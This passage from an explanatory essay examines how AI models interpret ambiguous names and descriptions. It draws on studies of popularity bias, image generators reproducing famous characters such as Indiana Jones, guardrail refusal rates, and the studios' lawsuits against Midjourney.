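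When one object stood out strongly, though, people usually chose it. Some pictures showed two identical blue boots and one blue mitt, and the speaker again said "blue". 69% of people who weren't told what the speaker said expected the speaker to mean the mitt, and 79% of those who heard "blue" chose it. RSA predicts a lower figure, 58%, because a speaker who meant the mitt could have said "mitt". People seem to have picked the odd one out and given little thought to what else the speaker might have said.

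A dominant referent is a more extreme case than the mitt. If the prior for the French capital is 0.90, a listener who uses only the prior will choose it, and so will one who reasons carefully about the speaker and ends up at 0.97. So when people take a famous name in its famous sense, that is no evidence that they reason as RSA describes, because they may be relying mostly on the prior.

A model doesn't have to copy human listeners, so how they interpret a name matters less than how speakers choose one. If people who mean the Texan city usually add "Texas", a bare "Paris" is evidence for France whether or not human listeners take the hint. The experiments support the theory better for speakers than for listeners. Frank and Goodman's predictions about speakers had a correlation of 0.98 with people's bets. In Sikos and colleagues' first experiment, speakers chose the more informative word 97%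 of the time when it was a shape word and 89% when it was a colour word.

These speakers' choices don't show whether people allow for fame. The formula that predicted the choices so well ignores salience, but coloured shapes have no fame to allow for.

The listeners also had little reason to try hard. Sikos and colleagues paid people 33 cents to play one round with a fictional partner called Robert, and half of them chose within 12 seconds. People may reason more about a friend in a real conversation. Sam's listeners did respond to subtle wording, although by Keysar's account they may have done so without considering what Sam expected them to know. It may be easier to notice what a speaker said than to think of what she could have said instead.

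### Estimating what strangers know

People who write for strangers can't adjust to each reader, so they need some idea of what the public knows. To study how people manage this, Kutlak and colleagues gave 29 people the names of celebrities and asked them to write descriptions from which an unseen reader could guess each name in one attempt.

Every description of Thomas Edison mentioned the light bulb. Many writers also gave more detail than a well-informed reader would need. One listed three of Ernest Hemingway's novels, any of which would have identified him, presumably in case the reader knew only one. Under the coordination argument, a user who means the less famous Paris would take the same kind of precaution. However, the writers had to describe each person without using the name, so the study doesn't show how often people would add a detail to a name.

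Kutlak and colleagues also tried to estimate public knowledge automatically, by counting the web pages that mention a person together with a fact. They asked 61 fluent English speakers whether statements about ten famous people were true. Ranking the true statements by page count gave much the same order as ranking them by how well people knew them, with a correlation of 0.73. Fussell and Krauss had earlier found a correlation of 0.67 between people's estimates of what others know and what others actually know. The two studies calculated their correlations differently, but a crude page count seems to be about as good a guide to public knowledge as people's intuition.

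The answers about Hemingway show how limited that knowledge is. Everyone agreed that he was a writer, 64% that he won the Nobel Prize, and 25% that he was born in Oak Park. Most of that 25% were probably guessing, since 27% agreed with the false statement that he was British.

An earlier test had ruled out a different measure, the share of pages about a fact that also mention the person. This share shows how strongly a fact points to one person, but it was unrelated to what people knew. A stranger can use a clue only if it is both distinctive and widely known. Only one person became Warden of the Royal Mint in 1696, for example, but few readers could identify him as Isaac Newton.

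Kutlak and colleagues wrote a program to test whether a computer could choose such clues. It favoured facts that were both well known and unusual, and stopped when more facts no longer narrowed the search much. Sixty Americans then tried to name 100 famous people from descriptions from this program and other sources. The table leaves out cases where the reader had never heard of the person or had the name on the tip of their tongue.

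| Source of the description | Correctly identified |
|---|---|
| A postgraduate student with access to the web | 82% |
| The new program | 47% |
| Short descriptions from DBpedia, a database based on Wikipedia | 29% |
| A standard older algorithm | 26% |

The DBpedia descriptions failed mainly because they were too vague, as "a famous English writer" would be. The older algorithm usually picked facts that readers didn't know. The student rarely made either mistake, but one careful writer who can look things up isn't a typical speaker.

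In 19% of all responses, readers said after seeing the name that they didn't know who the person was, although all these celebrities came from a published list of famous people. We can use that figure to estimate roughly how much it matters that some people, like the Shakespeare scholar who has never heard of the actress Anne Hathaway, don't know the famous bearer of a name. If 19% of the people who mean the less famous bearer don't know about the famous one, and the other numbers are the same as for Paris, the probability that a bare name has its famous meaning falls only from 0.97 to 0.96. But the percentage will vary widely between names, because a name that is famous in one country or to one generation may mean nothing to most people outside it.

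## Whether a model's sense of fame matches the user's

Every calculation about Paris so far has used an invented prior. A real model needs a source for its probabilities, and choosing the most probable candidate is only as reliable as those probabilities.

### Where a model's priors come from

Presumably, models treat things as famous if their training text mentions them often. This is hard to check because most developers keep their training text private. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) avoided this problem in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* by studying two models from OLMo, a family whose complete training text is public.

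They counted how often that text, about 7.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), mentions each of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products. They call this count *exposure*. They chose the 2,000 by taking a random sample of each of the five types and keeping the 200 entities with the highest counts and the 200 with the lowest. They then showed the models pairs of entities, asked which was more popular, and turned the answers into a ranking.

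The table shows how closely Wikipedia page views and the models' rankings each matched exposure. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

| Compared with exposure | All entities | 200 least mentioned of each type | 200 most mentioned of each type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Smaller model's ranking | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Larger model's ranking | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

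People generally look up the things that other people write about, and the models rank things in much the same order. But the scores in the first column make all three measures look better than they are, because the study left out everything of middling fame, and any measure that separates world capitals from hamlets will score well there. Among the 200 least-mentioned places, page views had no relation to exposure (−0.02), and the larger model's ranking had only a weak one (0.24).

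Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgements follow exposure more closely than they follow Wikipedia page views. Their table doesn't quite show this, since it reports only correlations with exposure and doesn't compare the judgements with page views directly. Still, it is hard to see how a model would learn who is famous except through exposure.

The study also provides little evidence about how a model weighs the different things a shared name can refer to. The researchers removed alternative names that could mean something else, such as "us" for the United States, because counting how often a spelling appears can't separate the two meanings. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of Fully, a Swiss town that seems very famous if you count every "fully" in English. Counting "Paris" would similarly credit both the French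 capital and the Texan city with every mention of either.

Even a perfect count would measure what people write about, not what users ask about. Horde-Vo, Duckham and He (2026), in *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?*, point out that writers mention Sydney alongside distant Melbourne more often than alongside Canada Bay, a Sydney suburb. Someone who lives in Canada Bay probably asks about it much more often than novelists and journalists write about it.

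Fame also changes after training ends. Mozafari and colleagues counted page views only up to the end of 2024, when OLMo's training text ends, because interest in some places, such as Greenland, may have grown a lot since then. Unless a model can search the web, its sense of who or what is famous won't reflect these changes.

### The right prior depends on the user

Suppose a user lives in Lamar County, Texas, and the model knows this. Of the people there who ask about a city called Paris, suppose 80% mean the Texan one and 20% the French one. With everything else as in the original calculation, the RSA model gives these results:

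- A speaker who means Texas says just "Paris" with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.61), or about 0.57.
- A speaker who means France does so with probability 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.61), or about 0.25.
- Multiplying by the priors gives 0.46 for Texas and 0.05 for France, so the bare name means Texas with probability of about 0.90.

From a typical user, the same word meant France with probability 0.97.

The figure of 0.90 depends on the user expecting the model to default to the local city. If she doesn't know that the model has her location, she will usually add "Texas" when she means Texas, so "Paris" alone lowers the probability of Texas from 0.80 to 0.49. Information about a user is therefore less useful if she doesn't know that the model has it. Since the model can't determine what she expects, it should give her both populations, which is better than guessing one city whether the probability is 0.90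 or 0.49.

For the odds to move from 9 to 1 in favour of France to 4 to 1 against, living in Lamar County must be 36 times as common among people who mean the Texan city as among people who mean the French one. That seems realistic for a small county, but not for the whole state. If living somewhere in Texas is ten times as common among people who mean the Texan city, a user in Houston means it with probability 0.53 before we consider her wording.

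A badly inflated prior causes errors once there is evidence about the user. Suppose a model's training text mentions the French city 1,000 times for each mention of the Texan one, and the model uses that ratio as its odds. When a stranger asks for the population of Paris, it gives the same answer as a model that starts from 9 to 1, so the error goes unnoticed. But if the user says they live in Lamar County, the same factor of 36 leaves the model with a 97% probability for France, when it should be 20%.

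Location is only one of the things that should shift the prior:

- The language of the request can matter. Someone who asks about Córdoba in Spanish and uses the Argentine *vos* probably means the city in Argentina, not the one in Spain.
- So can the user's profession. A machine-learning researcher who asks where Michael Jordan studied may well mean the Berkeley computer scientist.
- Earlier turns can settle the matter. After several questions about Shakespeare's will, "Anne Hathaway" is his wife.
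- Some models remember past conversations. If a user said last month that her son goes to school in Cambridge, Massachusetts, a question about Cambridge school holidays is probably about that one.

A model shouldn't treat all these clues as independent. A user's address in Lamar County and her earlier questions about Lamar County barbecue are partly the same evidence, and counting both in full would make the model too confident that she means Paris, Texas.

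However much a model knows about an account, it can't see much of the user's situation. Someone other than the account holder may be typing, or the user may be on holiday or copying a name from a page the model can't see. Most importantly, the model rarely knows whether the user has heard of the famous person, place or character that the request suggests.

A model can also give too much weight to information about the user. Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, gave five models requests that had nothing to do with place, such as writing the plot of an action film. When the models were given no location, their replies mentioned the user's country at most 0.04% of the time. When they added a short profile naming the country above the request, this rose to 17.2% for Gemini 3 Flash and 16.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude's rate was 3.8%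 when the country appeared in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, so the effect depends a lot on where the information appears.

An action film needs a setting, so choosing Sydney for an Australian user does no harm. The study didn't test names shared by several places, but the same habit of favoring places near the user could lead a model to suggest hotels in Paris, Texas, to a couple from surrounding Lamar County who want to honeymoon in Paris, France.

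### Defaults and plain errors

If a stranger asks for the population of Paris, the French city is a reasonable default even if she meant the one in Texas, because nothing she wrote pointed to Texas. If she asks for the population of Paris, Texas, and still gets the French figure, the model has made a plain error. In the RSA model, the French city's fit with those words is 0, and no prior, however high, can make up for that. Many studies of "popularity bias" are about errors of this second kind.

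*Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (Chen, Gudipati and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early test built from groups of namesakes, called AmbER sets. One group contains Abraham Lincoln the president and Abe Lincoln the jazz musician. Each question includes a detail that should fit only one namesake, as in "What musical instrument does Abe Lincoln play?" (the trombone). The researchers produced about 80,000 items for three tasks by writing templates and filling them in automatically from Wikidata, a public database. They then tested four retrieval systems, which find the Wikipedia article needed to answer a question.

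On questions about people, the best system ranked the right article first 77.1% of the time for the most famous bearer of a name and 59.1% for the others. Obscure people could be harder to find for many reasons, so the stronger evidence is how often the same system ranked a namesake's article above the right one. This happened for 28.7% of questions about less famous people and 3.7% of questions about the most famous. Some of the automatically generated questions are odd. In the paper's example, the answer to which battle Abe Lincoln fought in is the Second World War, although the question is supposed to be about the president. The systems also search for articles rather than hold conversations, so these figures are weak evidence about today's chatbots.

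Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *To Know or Not To Know?*, tested six chat models on 49 names that belong both to a company and to something else, such as Apple, Jaguar and Amazon. They confirmed that all six models could describe both. To find each model's preferred reading, they asked it to sort the names into groups. They then asked for a property that only one reading has, such as a founding year or a top speed, and checked whether the model had picked that reading, even if the fact it gave was wrong.

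| What the question contained | Preferred reading needed | Other reading needed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the property ("the founding year of Apple") | 85.4% | 74.5% |
| The property and the type ("the founding year of company Apple") | 99.0% | 85.1% |

When the request stated what kind of thing was meant, models made almost no errors if it was the reading they preferred, but still got about one in seven wrong if it was the other. When researchers asked for the date of birth of "a person Boeing", the model Mixtral replied that Boeing is a corporation. The company's Wikipedia page gets only about 1.5 times as many views as its founder's, so this error can occur without a large gap in fame. Perhaps it matters more that people seldom call William Boeing just "Boeing".

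With only 49 names, each one changes a model's score by about two percentage points, and all six models are now old. Even then, Llama-3 got all the less preferred readings right once the question stated the type. Asking a model to check its own answer helped less. GPT-3.5, for example, denied that Walt Disney was born on 5 December 1901 and then gave that as his date of birth.

*It Depends* (Ellinger and Groh, 2025) gives some reason to doubt that these models were just bad at using context. In its short conversations, a model first writes a sentence about each of several things, such as a helicopter and a drum, and the user then asks, "Why can it fly?" All five models tested handled more than 90% of such cases correctly in all five languages. GPT-4o, which both teams tested, still misread 16% of Sedova and colleagues' names when the question needed the less preferred reading. The tasks differ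 in other ways, but fame had little chance to interfere with a choice between things like a helicopter and a drum.

When the conversation also mentioned an owl, "it" could refer to two things, so Ellinger and Groh counted a reply as correct if it covered both, hedged or asked which was meant. The best model did this 70% of the time on average across the languages, while the weaker ones usually picked one of the two and explained that.

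### How a common pattern drowns out a stated detail

*Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied how such errors arise. The researchers asked an OLMo model for outstanding female AI scientists, and its list included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. They call this *knowledge overshadowing*, where a model answers much as it would if one of the conditions, in this case "female", weren't there.

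To measure the effect, the researchers trained five models on invented facts, such as where events took place, and made one kind of answer 10 to 100 times as common as another. They then asked questions whose correct answer was the rarer kind, and divided the rate at which a model gave the common answer by the rate at which it gave that answer when it was correct. On locations, as the ratio of common to rare answers increased from 10:1 to 100:1, this relative error rate rose from 51% to 74% for Llama-2-7B and from 29% to 76% for GPT-J-6B.

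In a sequel, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained small models from scratch on artificial text and fitted a formula:

R = α × log(P / P₀)

R is the error rate, P is how many times as common the dominant pattern is as the other one, and α and P₀ are constants that depend on the setting. Each doubling of P therefore adds the same amount to the error rate. This can't continue forever, because the rate can't exceed 100%, but it suggests that a very famous namesake is likely to cause more errors than a fairly famous one.

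The error rate also grew with model size, but this trend seems unlikely to hold for the largest models. The biggest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the text consisted of random tokens, so the models had no wider knowledge to use. Studies with real facts mostly find that more capable models do better.

The researchers' remedy, which is useful even if one doubts their formula, is to hide part of a request and check whether the model's predictions change. If they barely change, the model was probably ignoring the hidden part, so the method gives that part more weight. A user can run the same check by hand, for example by deleting "Texas" from a question about schools in Paris, Texas. If the answer stays the same, the model was not answering about Texas.

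### Famous answers to clear questions

Fame can also distort a model's choice when the question is unambiguous. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer, and separately asked them for the length of each river. They did the same for city populations, building heights and seven other quantities. Overall, the models would have done better on the comparisons if they had followed their own figures.

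Famous rivers are often longer, so the researchers built a balanced sample in which the larger thing was the more famous one exactly half the time. They also balanced the order of mention, the words usually associated with each thing, and whether the model's own figures were right. The models were about 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to be right when the larger thing was more famous. For example, a model that scored 50% when the smaller thing was more famous would score between 55% and 62.5% when the larger thing was. The order of mention had a bigger effect. Larger models relied more on their own figures, and all the models relied on them more when they reasoned step by step.

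*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that makes a stronger claim on weaker evidence. It tested 22 open models on multiple-choice questions and varied how famous the wrong answers were. The abstract reports that models chose popular wrong answers 66% of the time when every wrong option was more famous than the right one. But that figure comes from one model on one set of questions, and the design nearly guarantees a similar result, because any wrong answer the model gave had to be a more famous option. The model's accuracy was almost the same when all the wrong options were more famous (31.1%) as when they were chosen at random (31.2%).

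In another version of the test, the right answer was "None of the above", but the models chose it only 11% of the time. They chose the most famous name 34% of the time, so the two obscure names must have received the remaining 55%, or about 28% each. The models were therefore mostly avoiding "None of the above" rather than favouring the famous name.

The results for stronger models are more convincing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 65.1% of questions correctly with random wrong options, 58.7% when they were all more famous than the right answer, and 67.3% when they were all less famous. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores were 62.8%, 55.4% and 64.6%. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, dropped slightly less, from 70.1% to 64.5%. On questions designed to bring the problem out, more famous wrong options therefore lowered these models' scores by about six or seven points, which is a real weakness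 but far less than 66%. Newer models have since replaced all three.

### Who gets the wrong answers

When a model assumes the most famous meaning of a name, its errors always affect the same people. If it takes "Paris" to mean the city in France and is right 97 times in 100, all three errors affect users who mean Paris, Texas. Someone who lives there could ask ten questions about "Paris" without mentioning the state and get ten answers about France.

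People who share a celebrity's name are worse off, because they often aren't part of the conversation. If an employer asks a model about a job applicant and gets facts about a namesake, the applicant isn't there to correct the mistake. Models can also combine namesakes. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) collected 500 names, each shared by an average of 4.6 Wikipedia subjects, and showed that models can write biographies that mix true facts about several of them. Every sentence in such a biography may be true of someone, even though the person it describes doesn't exist.

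Banks look for news reports that link their customers to crime. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (2026) describes a system in which a language model judges whether an article is about a particular customer. The model relies on general knowledge from its training, which presumably covers a notorious fraudster much better than an innocent customer with the same name.

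*Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) reports that models sometimes fail to recognise names such as May, Jordan and Brown because they are also words, places or dates. A program that removes names from medical records to protect patients might therefore leave in the name Jordan. Models also seem to favour common first names, even when the choice doesn't matter. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models fill in blanks with one of two names. The models tended to choose the more popular one, though the names' gender and age associations had larger effects.

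Places often share names too, as Paris, Texas, does with Paris, France. One of the collections that Horde-Vo and colleagues used contains 118 news documents with about 1,000 labelled place names, 352 of which belong to more than one place.

A model that picks the right place or person may still answer badly, because models know less about obscure ones. *Big City Bias* (2024) found that models' answers about employers, commutes and salaries were more accurate for larger American cities. In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) gave models one fact about an actor and asked them to choose another fact about the same person. When the question left out the actor's name, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 98.5% of the time for well-known actors and 61.7% for obscure ones. Including the name raised its accuracy for obscure actors only to about 78%.

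This weakens one step of the coordination argument. A user who means the less famous candidate is supposed to add a detail, but a detail helps only if the model connects it with the right person. That user may need to add several details, while a user who means the more famous one adds none.

Language also matters. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) examines a database that researchers built by questioning an OpenAI model. The database was 91.5% English, largely because the questions were in English. But when a chain of linked facts passed from an English entry to a non-English one, it returned to English only 22.6% of the time. If the model's knowledge is divided like this, a poet who is famous among Vietnamese speakers may hardly register as a candidate when someone asks about her in English.

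The models Ellinger and Groh tested also did better in English and Chinese than in Arabic, French and Russian when "it" could refer to two things. They did worse when asked for simple language, with the highest average score falling from 70% (Qwen3-32B) to 38% (DeepSeek v3). Ellinger and Groh also report earlier results on words with several meanings, such as "bat". GPT-4o-mini acknowledged more than one meaning for 94% of English words when asked normally, 63% when asked for simple language, and 5% when asked to explain as if to a five-year-old. Children, language learners and people with cognitive impairments are the most likely to ask for simple answers, and they are probably among the least likely to notice that the model has explained the wrong thing.

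If a model knows nothing about the user and has to make a single guess about which Paris they mean, the French capital is still the best one. Assuming they mean Paris, Texas would fail 97 users for every three it helped.

That defence of the default is sound, but it applies to fewer cases than it might seem to. It doesn't justify an answer about the president when the question was about a trombonist, or an answer about France when the model knows the user lives in Lamar County. It also assumes that the default serves most users, which a count of training text can't establish. Developers could test this by counting how often users correct the model, although that would miss mistakes users never notice.

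Software can also check whether a name is ambiguous instead of guessing. *mimeo* (2026) describes a tool that collects a named expert's public work and turns it into instructions for an AI agent. Before it starts, it runs a web search and has a language model judge whether the name fits several notable people, because instructions that mixed an economist's work with a basketball coach's would be useless. If it does, the user picks one, and if no user is present the program stops. But the check looks only for notable people, so it would miss the ambiguity if the user meant a little-known economist who shares a name with one famous basketball coach.

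## When a description fits a famous character but names no one

A user who writes "Draw an archaeologist with a hat and a bullwhip" may want Indiana Jones, an invented archaeologist or whatever looks good. Unlike a user who asks about "Paris" and has some city in mind, she may not be thinking of anyone in particular. The model therefore has to decide whether she means a specific character before it tries to work out which one.

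### Is there anyone to identify?

In a forum argument about a picture of this kind, a commenter called MgB2 objected that the model had produced almost an exact copy of an Indiana Jones publicity photograph, even though the prompt left it free to draw a woman, another period or another kind of hat. Someone replied that nearly anyone would guess Indiana Jones in charades, and that a street artist would probably draw something similar.

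The street artist is a better comparison than charades, because a customer who asks for an archaeologist may want any archaeologist, while everyone playing charades knows that there is an answer. But a street artist can also ask whether the customer means someone like Indiana Jones.

One way to tell the readings apart is to change "an" to "the". "Draw the archaeologist with the hat and the bullwhip" makes sense only if the model can work out which archaeologist is meant, so it almost certainly refers to Indiana Jones. A user who was describing him would still get what she wanted after that change, but a user who wanted an invented archaeologist would not.

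The rest of the message often contains similar evidence. A user who writes "Put him in his usual leather jacket" seems to have an existing character in mind, while one who writes "Call her Edith" is creating a new one. A user who writes "Draw three archaeologists with hats and bullwhips" is very unlikely to want three copies of Jones.

The missing name is still evidence that the user doesn't mean Jones, unless they have forgotten it or have some reason not to type it. But "Paris" with nothing added is evidence that the user means the famous city, because it takes fewer words to specify than any other Paris.

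### What a whip is evidence of

A detail is evidence for Jones only if people who want him mention it more often than people who want somebody else. A hat fits him, but it also fits many other people who dug in the sun. National Geographic compares his style with that of early twentieth-century archaeologists such as Hiram Bingham, and describes the character as a homage to old action serials. Adventuring archaeologists also appeared in fiction decades before the film. DMR Books' *A. Merritt's "Adventurer Archaeologists"* (2024) discusses those in the stories of Merritt, a journalist who wrote fantasy fiction.

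Suppose that five in 100 people who ask for a picture of an archaeologist, without naming one, want Jones. Suppose also that people who want him are 1.5 times as likely as the others to mention a hat or a 1930s setting, three times as likely to mention a fedora, and 20 times as likely to mention a bullwhip. Multiplying the odds gives these probabilities:

| Details in the request | Probability that the user wants Jones |
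|---|---|
| None | 0.05 |
| A hat | 0.07 |
| A 1930s setting | 0.07 |
| A fedora | 0.14 |
| A bullwhip | 0.51 |
| A hat and a bullwhip | 0.61 |
| A fedora, a bullwhip and a 1930s setting | 0.83 |

The whip provides nearly all the evidence that the user means Indiana Jones. The last figure is probably too high, because anyone picturing an old adventure serial is likely to want the fedora, the whip and the 1930s together. Other fictional candidates include Lara Croft and Nathan Drake, whom the fan site Tropedia lists among characters in archaeologist's gear, though neither is known for a whip.

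The starting figure of 5% depends on most people who want Jones typing his name. Suppose nine in ten of them do, and the image service then starts refusing the name. If they all describe him instead, ten times as many descriptions come from people who want him, and the probability rises from 0.61 to 0.94. A name filter therefore makes a description much stronger evidence that the user wants the character the filter was meant to block.

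### How one character takes over a type

Image models learn from captioned pictures. If most captions that mention a whip-carrying archaeologist accompany stills from one film, a model will learn to draw such a person as the character in that film, down to the actor's face.

*Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests which words trigger a character most reliably. It compares keywords that a language model suggested, keywords whose numerical representation in the image model was closest to that of the character's name, and keywords that appeared most often alongside the name in various collections of text. Words that shared captions with the name in LAION, a public collection of captioned images, worked best. This is consistent with the captions causing the effect, although the researchers didn't retrain a model without them to check.

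Association explains why Jones is common, but a model can draw him even more often than he appears in its training data. If he appears in 60% of the relevant training pictures, a model that drew archaeologists in the same proportions would draw somebody else 40% of the time. But most image generators also use *guidance*, a setting that makes each picture fit the prompt more closely and reduces variety. This makes typical pictures even more common, so a request for four pictures may produce four versions of Jones.

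Removing studio artwork from the training data may not be enough to prevent this. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows recognisable pictures of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and Iron Man from CommonCanvas, a model trained only on photographs with Creative Commons licences. The paper also shows examples of the characters in the training data, presumably photographs of costumes and toys. However, the prompts named the characters and the pictures were generated with strong guidance, so they don't show how often a generic prompt would produce these characters.

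### What happened in the early tests

Luxi He and colleagues chose 50 popular characters, including Batman, Elsa and Pikachu, and had GPT-4 describe each one without naming it. They gave the descriptions to image generators and used GPT-4V to judge whether the character appeared in the resulting images. GPT-4V agreed with the majority of six human judges on 82.5% of 200 test images.

The main model, Playground v2.5, produced about 60% of the characters when given their names and about 48% when given 60-word descriptions. Five well-chosen keywords worked almost as well as a full description. "Videogame, plumber" produced Nintendo's Mario every time, but a slightly misspelt name usually failed.

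These results mix two different situations. Sixty words about a masked man in a black cape with a bat on his chest identify Batman, and a human artist would draw him too. The model has interpreted the description correctly, even if the image may raise legal questions. "Videogame, plumber" is closer to a generic request. Mario is still the obvious candidate, since few other video games star a plumber, but the model can't tell from those two words whether the user wanted an existing character.

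Some prompts in Marcus and Southen (2024), *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, describe no particular character. Southen, a film artist, found that the single word "screencap" made Midjourney produce close copies of film frames. "Animated toys" made OpenAI's DALL-E 3 produce well-known characters. That prompt doesn't specify which toys the user meant, so those characters appeared only because they were famous. Marcus and Southen found hundreds of recognisable characters in two weeks, but they picked the prompts by hand and didn't report how often other prompts failed to produce any. They compare such results to existence proofs, which show that something happens but not how often.

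### Fourteen image models in 2026

In March 2026, Hoag, Modas and colleagues at Sony, itself a large owner of films and games, tested 14 image models on 201 characters, celebrities and logos (*Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, 2026). They used 1,809 prompts and requested two pictures for each. Prompts that named the subject produced something recognisable about 50% of the time, compared with 27–28% for prompts that only described it.

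Results varied widely around the average. Descriptions of superheroes and villains produced something recognisable nearly half of the time, but descriptions of celebrities did so only 7–8% of the time. Part of this gap comes from the wording. The short description of Wonder Woman mentions a tiara, a lasso and her Amazonian heritage, whereas the one for Daniel Craig describes a tall, lean actor with short dark hair and blue eyes, which would fit many other actors.

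Both of those descriptions also use "this" ("this iconic character", "this actor"), which implies that the user has one individual in mind, so they don't quite test what happens when somebody asks for *a* superhero. Hoag and colleagues say their unnamed prompts can represent people who produce a character by accident. But a language model wrote each prompt from the character's name, and most people with no character in mind wouldn't list her accessories. An accidental request would probably be vaguer and might produce the character less often.

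The software that judged the pictures is another weakness. It was right about 68% of the time on a separate set of images, and tended to report famous characters where there were none. It also counted any character, celebrity or logo, not only the one in the prompt. For both reasons, the true rates may be lower. More popular subjects appeared 1.7 times as often as less popular ones, but that figure may also be too high because the software was probably better at recognising popular subjects.

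Services differ mostly in how often they refuse. The table shows results for 60-word descriptions of superheroes and villains. The last column gives the recognisable results divided by the share of requests the service didn't refuse.

| Model | Refused | Recognisable result | Recognisable share when not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0% | 59% | 59% |
| Nano Banana (Google) | 12% | 52% | 59% |
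| DALL-E 3 (OpenAI) | 22% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | 37% | 29% | 46% |
| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | 40% | 14% | 23% |
| Titan Image G2 (Amazon) | 66% | 17% | 50% |

Apart from Nova Canvas, the stricter services drew famous characters less often mainly because they drew fewer pictures. When Titan drew something, it was about as likely to be a recognisable character as a picture from DALL-E 3 was. Such a filter would give little help to a user who wanted an original superhero, since she would receive either a refusal or, half of the time, an existing hero.

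None of these studies surveyed users about what they wanted. If 61% of people who mention a hat and a whip want Indiana Jones, a model that draws him 61% of the time isn't drawing him more often than people want him. The rates show that descriptions often produce famous characters, but not how often users wanted something else.

### When somebody owns the character

If a model wrongly assumes that "Paris" means the French capital, probably only the user will suffer. If it draws Indiana Jones, the character's owner may object even when the user gets exactly what she wanted. If the picture has Harrison Ford's face, the actor has rights of his own.

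Nobody owns the idea of an archaeologist with a whip. According to He and colleagues, the law tends to define a character by its distinctive features taken together, and small ones can matter. The earliest version of Mickey Mouse, which had no white gloves, is out of copyright, but a picture of the later version with gloves could still infringe.

A model can therefore keep the type and leave out the character. *InGuard* (2026) describes a filter for image generators that blocks Doraemon, the blue robot cat from Japanese comics, but is meant to allow "a round blue robot animal without ears". This is the researchers' policy, not a legal test, and a court might be stricter because Doraemon himself has no ears.

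Owners may not like the lookalikes either. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that protection depends on the character being consistent across earlier works, so large numbers of AI variations could weaken the owner's claim.

Users who don't recognise the character have the most to lose. Suppose the owner of a small travel company has never seen an Indiana Jones film. She asks for an archaeologist with a hat and a bullwhip, gets a picture of Indiana Jones, and puts it on a poster. The picture looks right to her, so she has no reason to correct it. People who produce a character this way without meaning to may still face legal liability, He and colleagues warn.

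A user who wanted Jones will see at once if the model produces someone else, but one who wanted a new character may not notice that the model has produced Jones until the studio objects.

### The suits against Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in a federal court in California in June 2025. The law firm Sterne Kessler says that a subscriber can get an image of a character by entering a bare prompt that doesn't identify one. Warner Bros. Discovery also sued in September, and the court has since combined the cases. IPWatchdog's *Warner Bros. Complaint Alleges Midjourney's Copyright Infringement is 'Systematic' and 'Willful'* (2025) reports that the company's examples include the prompt "classic comic book superhero battle", which names no character but returned Warner Bros. characters.

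The studios accuse Midjourney of infringing copyright itself and of contributing to infringement by its users. If a user didn't ask for Superman by name, it seems easier to argue that the choice of Superman came from Midjourney's system, which helps the first claim, but harder to argue that Midjourney encouraged the user to copy him, which weakens the second.

Whether a company encouraged infringement matters more since the Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Cox v. Sony*. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, a company is now liable for contributing to infringement only if it intended the infringement. A plaintiff can prove intent by showing that the company actively induced infringement or that its service has no substantial lawful use. Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026) reports that Midjourney asked the court in July 2026 to reject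 the contributory claim, arguing that there was no evidence it had encouraged users to produce protected material. The studios replied that *Cox* still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

The judge had not ruled on that request by mid-October, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). On 29 September, a magistrate judge approved an agreement requiring Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers and experts all the images and videos it used to train versions 4 to 8, with their captions. The experts could then count how often "superhero" appears in captions beside Superman's name, much as He and colleagues did with public data. Even if Midjourney wins on the contributory claim, the court will still have to decide whether the company itself infringed.

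### Jones, a question or several archaeologists

The case for drawing Indiana Jones is strongest when the description leaves little doubt. Someone who asks for an archaeologist with a fedora, a whip and a fear of snakes is describing him. She may only want a birthday card for her brother and have forgotten the character's name. If so, drawing someone else would be a mistake, because she didn't leave the name out on purpose.

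Asking a question works better for the travel company. Asking "Do you want Indiana Jones, or an original character?" lets the owner know about the resemblance before she gets attached to a picture. It would also help to ask whether she plans to publish it, since that affects how much a mistake matters. But the model shouldn't offer Jones if the service won't draw him.

When people don't yet know what they want, the best response is to draw several distinct figures. To avoid drawing Indiana Jones four times, the model could first write four descriptions that vary the archaeologist's age, sex, clothes and period, and then draw each one.

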